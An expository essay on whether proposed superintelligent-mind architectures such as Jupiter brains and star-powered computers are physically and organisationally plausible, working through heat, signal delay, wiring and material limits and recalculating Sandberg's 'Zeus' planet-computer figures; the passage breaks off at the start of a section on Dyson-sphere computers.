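# Architectures for superintelligent minds: which are physically and organisationally plausible

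## The question, the proposals and the physical limits

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms human ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with people. Most later writers start from this definition, which allows the intellect to run on one digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

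Writers on the far future have proposed very different architectures for superintelligent minds. Some imagine a solid computer the size of a planet, others a swarm of machines around a star, a firm staffed by copies of one mind, or a market in which millions of programs trade services. Architecture here means both how a mind is arranged in matter (its size, density, energy supply and internal links) and how its parts divide work and reach decisions. The question is which architectures are physically possible, and which of those could function as organisations.

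### Layout and organisation are separate choices

A Jupiter brain is a single computer of roughly planetary size, and the same hardware could run one mind or many. Anders Sandberg, who did much of the early arithmetic on planet-sized computers, described both possibilities in a reply to a reader of his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* He said such a computer might hold one gigantic intellect spread across billions of processors, or a society of minds living in virtual realities.

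One mind can also span many machines, as the British statistician I. J. Good argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected intelligent machines to communicate "so as to be able to act as a single machine", and thought they would do this better than human committees, which rely on speech, a slow medium. He presumed that the organisation would be hierarchical. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". For example, he thought that if America and Russia each built such a machine, the two would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to join into one.

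Whether a link is "tight enough" depends on distance, signal speed and how fast each machine works, so the layout restricts which organisations are possible without determining which one is used. In an endnote, Good also raised a possible limit unrelated to signals. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He suggested this as a reason why genius is allied to madness, but added that there were more acceptable explanations.

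### The Jupiter brain and the networked collective

Most proposals fall somewhere between the Jupiter brain and the networked collective, in which the intelligence comes from many separate minds working together.

Good's best-known idea does not specify an architecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he accepted that computers had a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but still thought that the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a very large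 number of parts working at once.

The name "Jupiter brain" comes from the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s email forum for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human life and ability through technology, but who coined it is uncertain. In August 1999, Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, traced the idea to Keith Henson's plan to turn the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run versions of Keith Henson, and guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon had been the first to imagine a planet-sized mind. Robert Bradbury, who had been documenting the history, disagreed the same day. Bradbury (1999), replying under the same subject line, said that Henson claimed no ownership and that the source was probably Perry Metzger, on the private version of the list. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, still said only "most probably". The name is also slightly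 misleading, since Sandberg notes that the machine may be nowhere near Jupiter's size and need not resemble a brain. Bradbury already thought the Jupiter brain obsolete in 1999, when his message *M-Brains trump J-Brains* promoted a rival, the Matrioshka brain, built from nested shells around a star.

The material of these machines is called computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows, but the word began with a real design. Science News' *Computronium* (1990) was about CAM-8, a computer built around cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update according to their neighbours. According to the extract in Wiktionary's *computronium*, the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli thought of CAM-8 as an "element" that could mimic all other elements. By 1992 his colleague Norman Margolus was asking whether anyone could achieve "100% pure" computronium.

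It is doubtful that the pure form exists. Bradbury (2002) argued in *Computronium* that the best arrangement of matter depends on the problem. Hardware tuned for one calculation is poor at others, and rebuilding it takes time, energy and possibly rare elements, so a sensible builder would sometimes choose general-purpose hardware. If he is right, the most computation that physics allows depends on what the computer is for, and estimates of raw operations per second are probably loose upper bounds.

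### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible superintelligences by performance. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki describes one type, a speed superintelligence, as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation that copies a particular brain closely enough to think as it does. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints the passage.

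EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Corporations are the nearest existing thing. *Are corporations superintelligent* observes that they can design every part of a smartphone because the job can be split into human-sized pieces and done in parallel. They gain far less on work that can't be split up. They do not meet Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence, and his 1998 definition also excluded them.

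The last form is quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it as at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison for this difference is the gap between humans and other animals.

Speed, collective and quality superintelligence constrain design to different degrees, though none of them is itself a design. Speed favours small machines, because a faster mind spends more of its own subjective time waiting for each signal. A collective can be spread over long distances if its work divides into largely independent parts. Quality gives hardly any guidance about a machine's size or shape, and a physicist's estimate of operations per second is weak evidence of how well a machine would think.

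### Heat

Computers make heat, and some of that heat is unavoidable. Take a register that holds one unknown bit. It may be in either of two states, and resetting it to zero leaves only one. The entropy of a system grows with the logarithm of the number of states it might be in, so the reset lowers the register's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore take up at least as much, which at temperature T means a minimum amount of heat:

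E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. It is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space.

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is tiny, but it adds up in dense, fast machinery. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considered a cubic centimetre of molecular machinery that stores 10¹² bits and erases each of them 10¹⁵ times a second. It would dissipate 2.8 million watts, which would vaporise the material. That switching rate is also close to an upper limit, because much above 10¹⁵ transitions a second the energies involved exceed those of chemical bonds and the machine starts to break up. Since individual processors cannot keep getting faster forever, Sandberg concluded, as Good had by a different route, that great computing power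 has to come from many elements working in parallel.

Reversible computing erases no information, so the machine could run each step backwards and the Landauer limit does not apply to individual steps. A real reversible machine would still give off some heat, because correcting errors and taking in information from an unpredictable world erase bits.

Whatever heat a machine makes has to leave through its surface, and here size works against the builder. Suppose that each cubic metre of a solid sphere gives off P watts. The whole sphere makes (4/3)πr³P watts. At surface temperature T it radiates 4πr²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Doubling the radius multiplies the heat by eight and the surface by only four. Setting the two expressions equal gives the largest radius that the sphere can have without getting hotter than T:

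r = 3σT⁴ / P

Sandberg's blog post calculates the limits for a sphere at 3,600 kelvin, about the point where molecular matter melts. If the sphere produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a density close to that of ordinary processor chips, its radius cannot exceed 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain the limit is 2 kilometres, and a planet-sized sphere could produce only 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre. Even these figures are optimistic, since no one would choose to run a computer at its melting point. His 1999 paper puts the tolerable maximum nearer 1,000 kelvin. Because the maximum radius is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature, this reduces the 29-centimetre radius to less than 2 millimetres.

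The formula describes a bare sphere with no coolant pipes, which is about the worst case. Pumped coolant and large external radiators help a great deal, but the pipes take up room and push the processors further apart. In Sandberg's model of a sphere with internal cooling, once the sphere is large enough, the share of its volume left for computing falls in proportion to 1/r.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh listed physical limits among the reasons to doubt runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied that the limits exist but may be too far off to affect what people observe. He is probably right about the total amount of computing available, but he is wrong about the shape of the machine, because the cooling limit already applies to a solid ball of ordinary processors small enough to carry.

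### Distance and the delay ratio

No signal travels faster than light, so a message across a length L takes at least L/c, where c is 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. In a nanosecond, light covers 30 centimetres. Whether a delay hurts depends on how much the machine could have done in the meantime, and Sandberg's paper measures this with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The step time is the duration of one basic operation, such as a clock cycle or the firing of a neuron. The delay ratio, S, is the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system.

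| System | Length | Signal speed | Step time | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | about 1 |
| Microprocessor | 1 cm | 3 × 10⁷ m/s | 1 nanosecond | about 0.3 |
| Picosecond machine, 9,000 km in radius | 9,000 km | 3 × 10⁸ m/s | 1 picosecond | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same machine, slowed down | 9,000 km | 3 × 10⁸ m/s | 0.03 seconds | 1 |

The entry for the brain is rough. Sandberg's blog post uses a range of measured delays instead of a single typical one and gets values from 0.1 to 10. In the picosecond machine (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), a signal from the centre to the surface takes 9 × 10⁶ metres divided by 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, which is 0.03 seconds, or thirty billion steps. Sandberg's figure for a planet-sized design of this radius is 4 × 10¹⁰, because he used the average distance between two points on the surface instead of the radius.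 The difference is unimportant. If each picosecond step counted as one millisecond of a neuron's time, a one-way message from the centre to the surface would take almost a year.

A builder who wants S near 1 can shrink the machine or slow its clock. At picosecond steps, the largest machine with S = 1 is 0.3 millimetres long. At planetary size, the clock must slow to about 33 steps a second, sacrificing nearly all the hardware's speed. Sandberg favours an intermediate option, a hierarchy of small modules. Each module synchronises internally, meaning that its parts reach a shared state before any of them continues, and the modules exchange results on slower timescales to form a larger whole.

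Sandberg cites the human brain as evidence that such a hierarchy can still be one mind. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when needed. The conscious mind, which works over hundreds of milliseconds, sees itself as unitary and credits itself with actions that began elsewhere. He conjectures that more levels would allow much larger minds. This is reasonable, but the brain has a delay ratio of about 1, and applying the analogy to a ratio of thirty billion means extrapolating very far from one example. A hierarchy might equally well produce the civilisation he describes in the blog post, which seems more like a society than a mind because it finds the universe moving at a comfortable pace while its individual members find it frozen.

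Wiring poses a further difficulty. According to *CAM-8* (Margolus, 1993), computing can reach the greatest density physics permits only if it copies the locality of physical law, which in practice means that elements exchange signals only with their immediate neighbours. That suits simulating fluids very well, but nobody knows whether it suits thinking, where any memory may be relevant to any other.

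### Energy and matter

The remaining limit is supply. If a machine receives W watts and spends all of it on erasing bits at temperature T, the Landauer limit caps its rate:

bits erased per second = W / (kT ln 2)

The Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A machine that captured all of it and worked at room temperature could erase at most 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A colder machine could erase more bits per joule, but it would need a much larger surface to radiate the same power.

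Sandberg puts the mass of the solar system outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, at about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or some 28 times the mass of the Earth. Much of that will be the wrong element for any particular design. Bradbury notes in his message on computronium that a builder whose technology depends on a scarce element will run out of that element long before running out of mass, unless the builder makes more through nuclear reactions, which takes energy and time.

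Some of these limits favour a compact machine and others a spread-out one. A compact machine is easy to supply with power and signals cross it quickly, but it is hard to cool. Spreading the machine out makes cooling easier and lets it collect more sunlight, but signals then take longer to travel between its parts. Sandberg described this trade-off in 1999, and much of the disagreement over physical designs is about which drawbacks to accept.

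### What each proposal has to answer

The physics of a design closes when its energy supply, heat removal, mass, strength and signal delay all work at the same time, under the same assumptions. It is easy to break this requirement by quoting the storage capacity of a cold machine alongside the speed of a hot one.

Whether the parts can act as one depends physically on the delay ratio, but it also depends on their goals. A coherent mind is a system whose parts stay bound to one set of goals and act as one agent, rather than as a loose federation of minds. Good communication does not guarantee this, since members of a committee can hear each other perfectly well and still want different things.

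Good assumed, without elaborating, that the system would reach decisions through a hierarchy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) offers a more careful notion. It defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy from inside and outside. The definition covers authority but not hardware, so a singleton could run on scattered machines, and a planet-sized computer full of conflicting minds might have no such agency.

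Proposals also differ in their level of modelling, which is how far anyone has worked them out. From least to most developed, the levels are an argument in words, a numerical estimate, a formal model, a simulation, and a system that someone has built and measured. Good's linked oracles are an argument in words, and Sandberg's superobjects are a numerical estimate. Sandberg acknowledged that his estimate leaves out limits of computability, learning, algorithmic complexity and software reliability, which he thought might be harder to overcome than the physical limits.

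A place at the top of the scale does not settle the matter either, because a small working system may be a poor guide to a large one. In his notes, Good reports R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on organisations of parts, including artificial neural networks, could be very misleading when there were too few parts. Fairthorne compared this to the scale effect in mechanical engineering, where a model can behave quite differently from the full-sized machine.

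## A solid computer the size of a planet

The appendix to Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches three enormous computers named after figures from Greek myth. One runs on the light of a star, another uses matter as dense as an atomic nucleus, and the third, Zeus, is a Jupiter brain. The sketch of Zeus is specific enough to check. Some of its numbers are wrong by a factor of a billion, but correcting them weakens the design less than one might expect.

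Zeus is a sphere of nearly solid diamondoid, which is carbon bonded much as it is in diamond. It has a radius of 9,000 kilometres, a temperature of 4 kelvin and a mass of about 10²⁵ kilograms, or 1.8 times that of Earth. Its processors and memory are grouped into nodes, each 0.3 millimetres across. Light crosses a node in a picosecond, which is also the time of one switching step, so every node has a delay ratio of 1. A shield around the sphere keeps out radiation and carries radiators. Fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

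The carbon alone comes to about 6% of the solar system's mass, not counting the Sun or any hydrogen and helium elsewhere. Sandberg suggested taking it from the cores of gas giants or drawing it out of a star.

### How large a diamond can get

A large enough diamond crushes itself. Sandberg estimated the breaking point from a single carbon bond, which has an energy E of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a length l of 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. In a cubic lattice each bond supports an area of l², so a pressure P pushes on it with a force of Pl². Forcing two atoms together means pushing through a distance l, which takes work Pl³. The crystal gives way when this work equals the bond energy:

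P = E / l³ ≈ 1.64 × 10¹¹ pascals

That is 0.16 terapascals, or about 1.6 million atmospheres. The pressure at the centre of a sphere with radius R and uniform density ρ is

P = 2πGρ²R² / 3

where G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two pressures equal, with diamond's density of 3,510 kilograms per cubic metre, gives a maximum radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Zeus, at 9,000, has a central pressure of about 85% of the limit. The maximum radius is inversely proportional to density, so a builder who made the material half as dense could double the radius and use four times the mass, at the price of longer delays.

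Diamond can probably withstand more pressure than this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures*, cite experiments in which diamond under steadily rising pressure did not turn into BC8, a denser form of carbon, even at 2 terapascals, about 12 times Sandberg's figure. At a fixed density, 12 times the pressure would allow 3.5 times the radius, or about 34,000 kilometres. But density rises with pressure. Sun and colleagues made BC8 by letting a laser-driven shock die away inside a diamond, and measured a density of about 7.2 grams per cubic centimetre at a little under 1 terapascal. That is twice the density of ordinary diamond, and doubling the density would halve the allowed radius. These high-pressure experiments also last only nanoseconds, and the survival of a crystal does not show that an optical cable would still work.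 Sandberg's limit is rough, and perhaps too low by a factor of two.

Sandberg also considered ways to hold up something heavier than Zeus, which needs no such support. Streams of magnetic pellets could race around the equator in opposite directions, and the magnets that bent their paths would be pushed outward. Or every component could carry the same electric charge, so that repulsion cancelled gravity. But pellets radiate energy when they change direction, and a charged planet attracts opposite charges from space. Sandberg called these "Rube Goldberg solutions". He thought that a structure with well-balanced forces had no physical size limit, and that materials, energy and security would limit its size first.

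### Mostly cable

Only a very small part of Zeus does any computing. Sandberg assumed a small-world network, in which most of a node's links go to its neighbours and a few go to distant nodes, so that a short chain of links joins any two nodes. Each node has 100 links, and 1% of all links are long. Two nodes share each link, so there is one long link for every two nodes.

A long link is an optical channel with a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, a square 100 nanometres on a side. Two random points on the surface of a sphere of radius r are 4r/3 apart on average, which for Zeus is 12,000 kilometres. Each node's share of long cable therefore takes up

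0.5 × (1.2 × 10⁷ m) × (10⁻¹⁴ m²) = 6 × 10⁻⁸ m³

Each node takes up 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. The cable is thin, but it takes up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes.

Sandberg considered putting the nodes in a central core, in clusters scattered through the interior, or in a surface layer with the cables running beneath it. He chose the surface layer, which he called a cortex, because it wastes the least volume and puts the sources of heat next to open space. Dividing the sphere's volume of 3.05 × 10²¹ cubic metres by 2,200 leaves 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres for nodes, enough to cover the whole surface to a depth of 1,350 metres. On a model of Zeus the size of a football, this layer would be thinner than a coat of paint. The pressure at the bottom of the layer is only about 400 atmospheres, compared with 1.4 million for the cables that pass through the centre.

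A little algebra turns up something that the paper does not mention. If v is the volume of a node, k its number of links, p the share of links that are long and a their cross-section, then

thickness = v / (2pka)

and the radius has cancelled out. A planet twice as wide would have the same 1,350 metres of processors, four times as many nodes and eight times as much volume, with all the extra depth going to cable. The result is also very sensitive to the width of the cables. Sandberg's are narrower than a wavelength of visible light, which is generous. If they were a micrometre wide, the layer would shrink to 13.5 metres.

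Computer scientists had already reached similar results by formal proof. Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, studied highly symmetrical networks in which a few hops connect any two processors. If the processors, packed as tightly as possible, would fill a ball of radius R, and the longest route takes D hops, then the average link is at least 7R/(16D) long. This holds even for wires that have no thickness and can pass through one another. Wires with thickness push the processors apart, so the wires must be longer, which takes up still more room. For his main example, Vitanyi concluded that the volume needed by N processors grows as N^(3/2). *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) restates the matching general result, that a volume proportional to N^(3/2) is enough for any network with few links per node. Zeus follows the same law, since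 its number of nodes grows with the square of its radius and its volume with the cube.

Random wiring does not help either. Vitányi (1994) showed in *Multiprocessor architectures and physical law* that highly irregular networks also need very long links, and concluded that only regular networks with many hops, such as meshes, scale well. A mesh version of Zeus, with links only between neighbours, could consist entirely of nodes, about 10³² of them. A message from the surface to the centre would have to pass through about thirty billion nodes.

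Light beams in empty space can cross without interfering, so they could replace wires, at least in small machines. In *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers*, Zinoviev (2011) modelled a smaller machine with the same layout as Zeus, with 50,000 processors on the surface of a sphere and copper wires inside. Heat removal alone would have allowed a diameter of 4.9 metres, but the wires required 9.8 metres. Replacing them with beams reduced the estimate to about 3.3 metres. Sandberg also allowed for beams in Zeus, but they work badly over such long distances. Light with a wavelength of half a micrometre, leaving an opening as wide as a node, spreads by about 1/600 of a radian. After 12,000 kilometres, the beam is 20 kilometres wide and lands on about 3 × 10¹⁵ nodes. Groups of nodes could share large telescopes, but they would then also have to share each telescope's capacity.

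Brains are laid out much like Zeus, with processing in a folded outer sheet and long fibres, the white matter, underneath. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that in mammals with folded brains, the white matter grows as the 1.28 power of brain volume, and the area of the cortex grows as roughly the 2/3 power of the white matter. Zeus has the same 2/3 relation between its surface and its interior because it is a sphere, while the cortex reaches it by folding, which Sandberg did not use in his design.

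### Recounting the nodes

Sandberg gave Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes. That can't be right, because nodes of the size he specified would fill about the volume of the Sun. A recalculation from his own inputs divides the volume of the layer by the volume of a node:

(1.4 × 10¹⁸ m³) / (2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ nodes

At one operation per node per picosecond, the machine performs 5 × 10²⁸ × 10¹² = 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The paper gives 10⁴⁹. Its number of links differs by the same factor of a billion, because each node has 50 links.

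It also changes how much the links can carry, this time in the machine's favour. Sending a bit through a channel with noise temperature T takes an energy of at least kT. Sandberg allowed 10¹⁰ watts for the whole machine, the most that it can radiate at 4 kelvin. Sharing this among all the links gives each a maximum product of temperature and bandwidth:

10¹⁰ / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.5 × 10³⁰) ≈ 290 kelvin-bits per second

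| Quantity | Sandberg's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Operations per second | 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Links | 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Temperature × bandwidth, per link | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ K·bit/s | 290 K·bit/s |
| Noise temperature needed for a million bits a second | about 10⁻¹³ K | 3 × 10⁻⁴ K |

Communication looks hopeless with the printed figures but only slow with the corrected ones. At a noise temperature of 4 kelvin, each link could carry about 70 bits a second, or one bit for every 14 billion steps of the node. If the builder devoted the whole budget to the long links, each could carry about 7,000 bits a second. These rates are pessimistic because they assume that all the energy in a channel is lost. Sandberg expected the true loss to be a few orders of magnitude smaller, which would raise the rates proportionally. The overhead of communication between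 reversible parts is a harder question, and *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) describes it as significant and even prohibitive.

The corrected operation count may be much too low because it treats each node as a single processor. A node 0.3 millimetres wide has room for a large cluster of molecular processors, so Sandberg thought the count could understate the total by up to twelve orders of magnitude. More processing would not require thicker cables, but it would make the heat problem worse.

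### Ten gigawatts for a planet

The 10¹⁰ watts come from the temperature. A bare sphere at 4 kelvin, facing a universe at 3 kelvin, loses heat at a rate of

4πr²σ(4⁴ − 3⁴) ≈ 10¹⁰ watts

This is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The heat leaves through an area twice the surface of the Earth, so each square metre gets rid of ten millionths of a watt. Supplying the power would be easy, since perfectly efficient fusion reactors would use about half a tonne of hydrogen a year.

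At 4 kelvin the Landauer limit is 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the power budget allows 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Zeus performs 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, so only about one in 2 × 10⁸ can erase a bit. A single node performs a trillion steps a second and can erase about 5,000 bits in that time. If the nodes are clusters with a trillion times the throughput, only about one operation in 2 × 10²⁰ can erase a bit. Zeus is therefore possible only if nearly all its operations are reversible, and Sandberg designed it that way.

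Error correction draws on the same budget. If the whole layer were memory, at the density of 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre that Sandberg quotes for molecular storage, it would hold about 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The machine could correct each of them only once in 800,000 years. At 4 kelvin, thermal errors almost vanish as long as the energy barrier protecting each bit is higher than 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg expected cosmic rays to be the main cause of errors and relied on the shield to keep them out.

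The paper also leaves out the problem of sunlight. A black sphere the size of Zeus at the Earth's distance from the Sun would absorb 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, 35 million times its budget. Even at Neptune's distance it would absorb nearly 40,000 times too much. Without protection, it would have to be about 6,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is to stay at 4 kelvin. A mirror would help, and Sandberg proposed one when a reader of his blog asked about radiators, but he added that even the faint heat from the back of the mirror might be troublesome for a very cold machine.

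The other problem is cooling the planet to begin with. When gravity pulls 10²⁵ kilograms into a ball this size, it releases about 5 × 10³² joules, as much as the Sun gives off in two weeks. At 10¹⁰ watts, Zeus would need more than 10¹⁵ years to lose that energy. The builders would have to capture it as work while they lowered the material into place, or radiate it early, while the material was still hot.

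The machine doesn't have to run at 4 kelvin. At 300 kelvin the same surface would radiate 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and although each erasure would take 75 times as much energy, the machine could perform about 600,000 times as many of them. One operation in 300 could then erase a bit. The machine would need nearly three times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, and thermal errors would return. Still, a warm Zeus looks easier to build than a cold one.

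### Hotter, slower and smaller

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg instead analysed the heat problem by starting with the hardware's power density. The table adds quantum-dot logic to his limits for a bare sphere at 3,600 kelvin, and its last column applies the same formula at 1,000 kelvin.

| Hardware | Heat, watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 1,000 K |
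|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at 100 watts per cubic centimetre | 100,000,000 | 29 cm | 1.7 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic at full speed | 62,000 | 470 m | 2.7 m |
| Tissue with a human brain's power density | 14,000 | 2 km | 12 m |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% of full speed | 62 | 470 km | 2.7 km |

In Sandberg's model of quantum-dot logic, which represents bits by the positions of single electrons in tiny traps, the heat produced in each cubic metre falls with the square of the speed. Running at about 3% of full speed therefore cuts this heat a thousandfold and allows the computer's radius to be a thousand times as large. Each cubic metre does less, but there are a billion times as many, so the total rate of computation rises about thirty-million-fold. The slower clock also lets the regions that can stay in step grow about 30 times wider, but because the whole machine grows a thousand times wider, it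 becomes less unified, with some 30,000 times as many separate regions.

Heat tolerance helps even more. If the hardware could withstand twice the temperature, the maximum radius would rise by a factor of 16 and the total computation by a factor of 4,096.

Pumped coolant allows larger machines, and Sandberg worked out how much room the pipes would need. As the ball grows by a thin shell, the pipes for everything underneath have to pass through that shell. If V is the volume of working hardware inside radius R, P its heat per cubic metre and X the heat that a square metre of pipe can carry away, then

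dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

Sandberg took X as 100,000 watts per square metre. For quantum dots running at full speed in a sphere of 1 kilometre radius, his formula gives about 20 million cubic metres of hardware, or 0.5% of the sphere's volume. (The post gives 7.7 million, which does not follow from the formula.) At 3% of full speed, the hardware fills 86% of the sphere.

For a very large sphere, V approaches 4πR²X/P. This is the volume of a surface layer with thickness X/P, which is 1.6 metres for the fast version and 1.6 kilometres for the slow one. The second figure is close to Zeus's 1,350 metres by coincidence, but past a certain size, pipes and cables both leave room for computing hardware only in proportion to the surface area. The cooling model leaves out cables, though Sandberg noted that wiring would probably be significant too.

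He concluded that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier. He also concluded that any planet-sized machine would be reversible or mostly passive storage, since processors "tend to be hot and small". The corrected figures for Zeus support him. Zeus is reversible by design, and it can make so few erasures that it would work much better as an archive than as a processor.

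### Would a smaller machine be a better mind?

The main objection to Jupiter brains, that signals take too long to cross them, predates the Zeus design. In October 1998, during a debate on the Extropians list, Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think "when light takes nearly a second to cross your brain". (For Jupiter itself, it takes about half a second.) The only use he could see for Jupiter-sized computers was to house trillions of uploads, or copied human minds, in one shared reality.

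John Clark had tried to work out where the limit lies. Signals in the human brain travel at about 100 metres a second and light is three million times faster, so a brain using light could be 600 miles wide with the same internal delay as a human one. He thought anything much larger would seem more like a colony of very similar, closely cooperating individuals, though he called this a matter of taste. He also said the 600-mile brain would think at least three million times faster than a person, but that is true of its parts at most, because a thought that needs the whole brain has to wait as long for signals to cross it as in a human head.

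Sandberg's paper gives a looser limit. He reasoned that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delay began to slow it down. Zeus, at 18,000 kilometres across, is well within that limit, but delay would become a problem if the mind ran faster.

Keith Henson argued in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that uploaded people would compete to think faster and would push their speed to the limit. Sandberg once named Henson's plan for Jupiter as the origin of the idea of a planet-sized computer. At a million times human speed, two minds must be within 300 metres of each other for the wait for a reply to feel no longer than two seconds. Henson imagined a hollow sphere of that width, with minds the size of coffee cups packed one layer deep over its surface. It would hold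 28 million people, draw about 540 gigawatts and lie in the deep ocean for cooling. Every further tenfold gain in speed would cut the population a hundredfold. On this view, even a brain the size of the Moon would have no future.

By the same measure, a message across Zeus would take about 17 subjective hours. That rules out conversation, but people ran large organisations by letter for centuries with worse delays. Henson also assumed that nearly all uploads would choose thinking fast over living in a large community, since the speed of light prevents them from having both. This is a plausible prediction about people, but it doesn't limit what can exist.

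Communication delay already constrains AI training in the same way. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), if a training system can tolerate only a millisecond of delay, its machines must be within roughly 100 kilometres of each other, however much bandwidth they have.

Replying to Grant, Den Otter (1998) suggested in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians* that a Jupiter brain could run its "essential self" on a small part of its mass and use the rest for backup or as an unconscious platform. This works, but it concedes most of Grant's objection, because the part that thinks is then a small machine with a very large store of data.

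Sandberg's reply was the hierarchy of modules, which in Zeus would keep the delay ratio near 1 at every level. A node of 0.3 millimetres would work in picoseconds, a module 30 centimetres wide in nanoseconds, one of 300 metres in microseconds and one of 300 kilometres in milliseconds. The whole planet would complete a step about every 60 milliseconds, or some 16 times a second, which is a reasonable pace for a mind. Each node would complete 60 billion steps during each planet-wide step.

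A hierarchy like this can work when the lower levels settle nearly everything themselves and pass only short summaries upwards. Some evidence suggests that brains move in this direction as they get larger. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species across a 350-fold range of brain size and found that larger brains have sparser long-range connections, longer communication paths and more local clustering. These brains still work as single minds, but the largest is human, and nobody has built or simulated anything close to Zeus. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting about minds powered by black holes, gives delay more weight, suggesting that it may matter more than the power supply in determining whether such a system is one intelligence or a looser federation of sub-minds.

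So delay does not rule out a planet-sized mind, as long as its highest-level thoughts can be slow. It is harder to see why anyone would build one as a solid ball. With Sandberg's nodes and links, long cables take up less room than the nodes in any ball smaller than about 5 kilometres in radius. A ball of that size would hold about 10²² nodes, and signals would cross it in 1/1,700 of the time they take to cross Zeus. The material for one Zeus would make five billion of these balls, which together would have about 1,100 times as many nodes as Zeus and slightly more cooling for each node.

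The builder would lose direct cable between any two parts and would also have to keep the balls apart to cool them. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury considered nested layers of small Jupiter brains and pointed out that each would heat the ones around it. Beyond a certain point, the computing capacity lost to shielding and extra cooling outweighs the benefit of short delays inside each ball. If the balls were spread out enough for each to radiate its heat into cold sky, many of the links between them would be longer than any in Zeus.

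## Computers powered by a whole star

The ten gigawatts that a cold planet-sized computer can radiate are about one part in 4 × 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. A builder who wants to use the rest has to spread the hardware out so that each piece sits in sunlight and can radiate heat into dark sky. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an expanding civilisation might surround its star in this way to gain living space. Astronomers call the result a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm to stress that it consists of many separate objects. Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker*, according to a historical review by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020).

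### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury wanted to use the star's energy for thinking. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he argued that a body the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He later wrote, in December 1999, that a planet-sized computer would spend more than 99.999% of its power circulating coolant.

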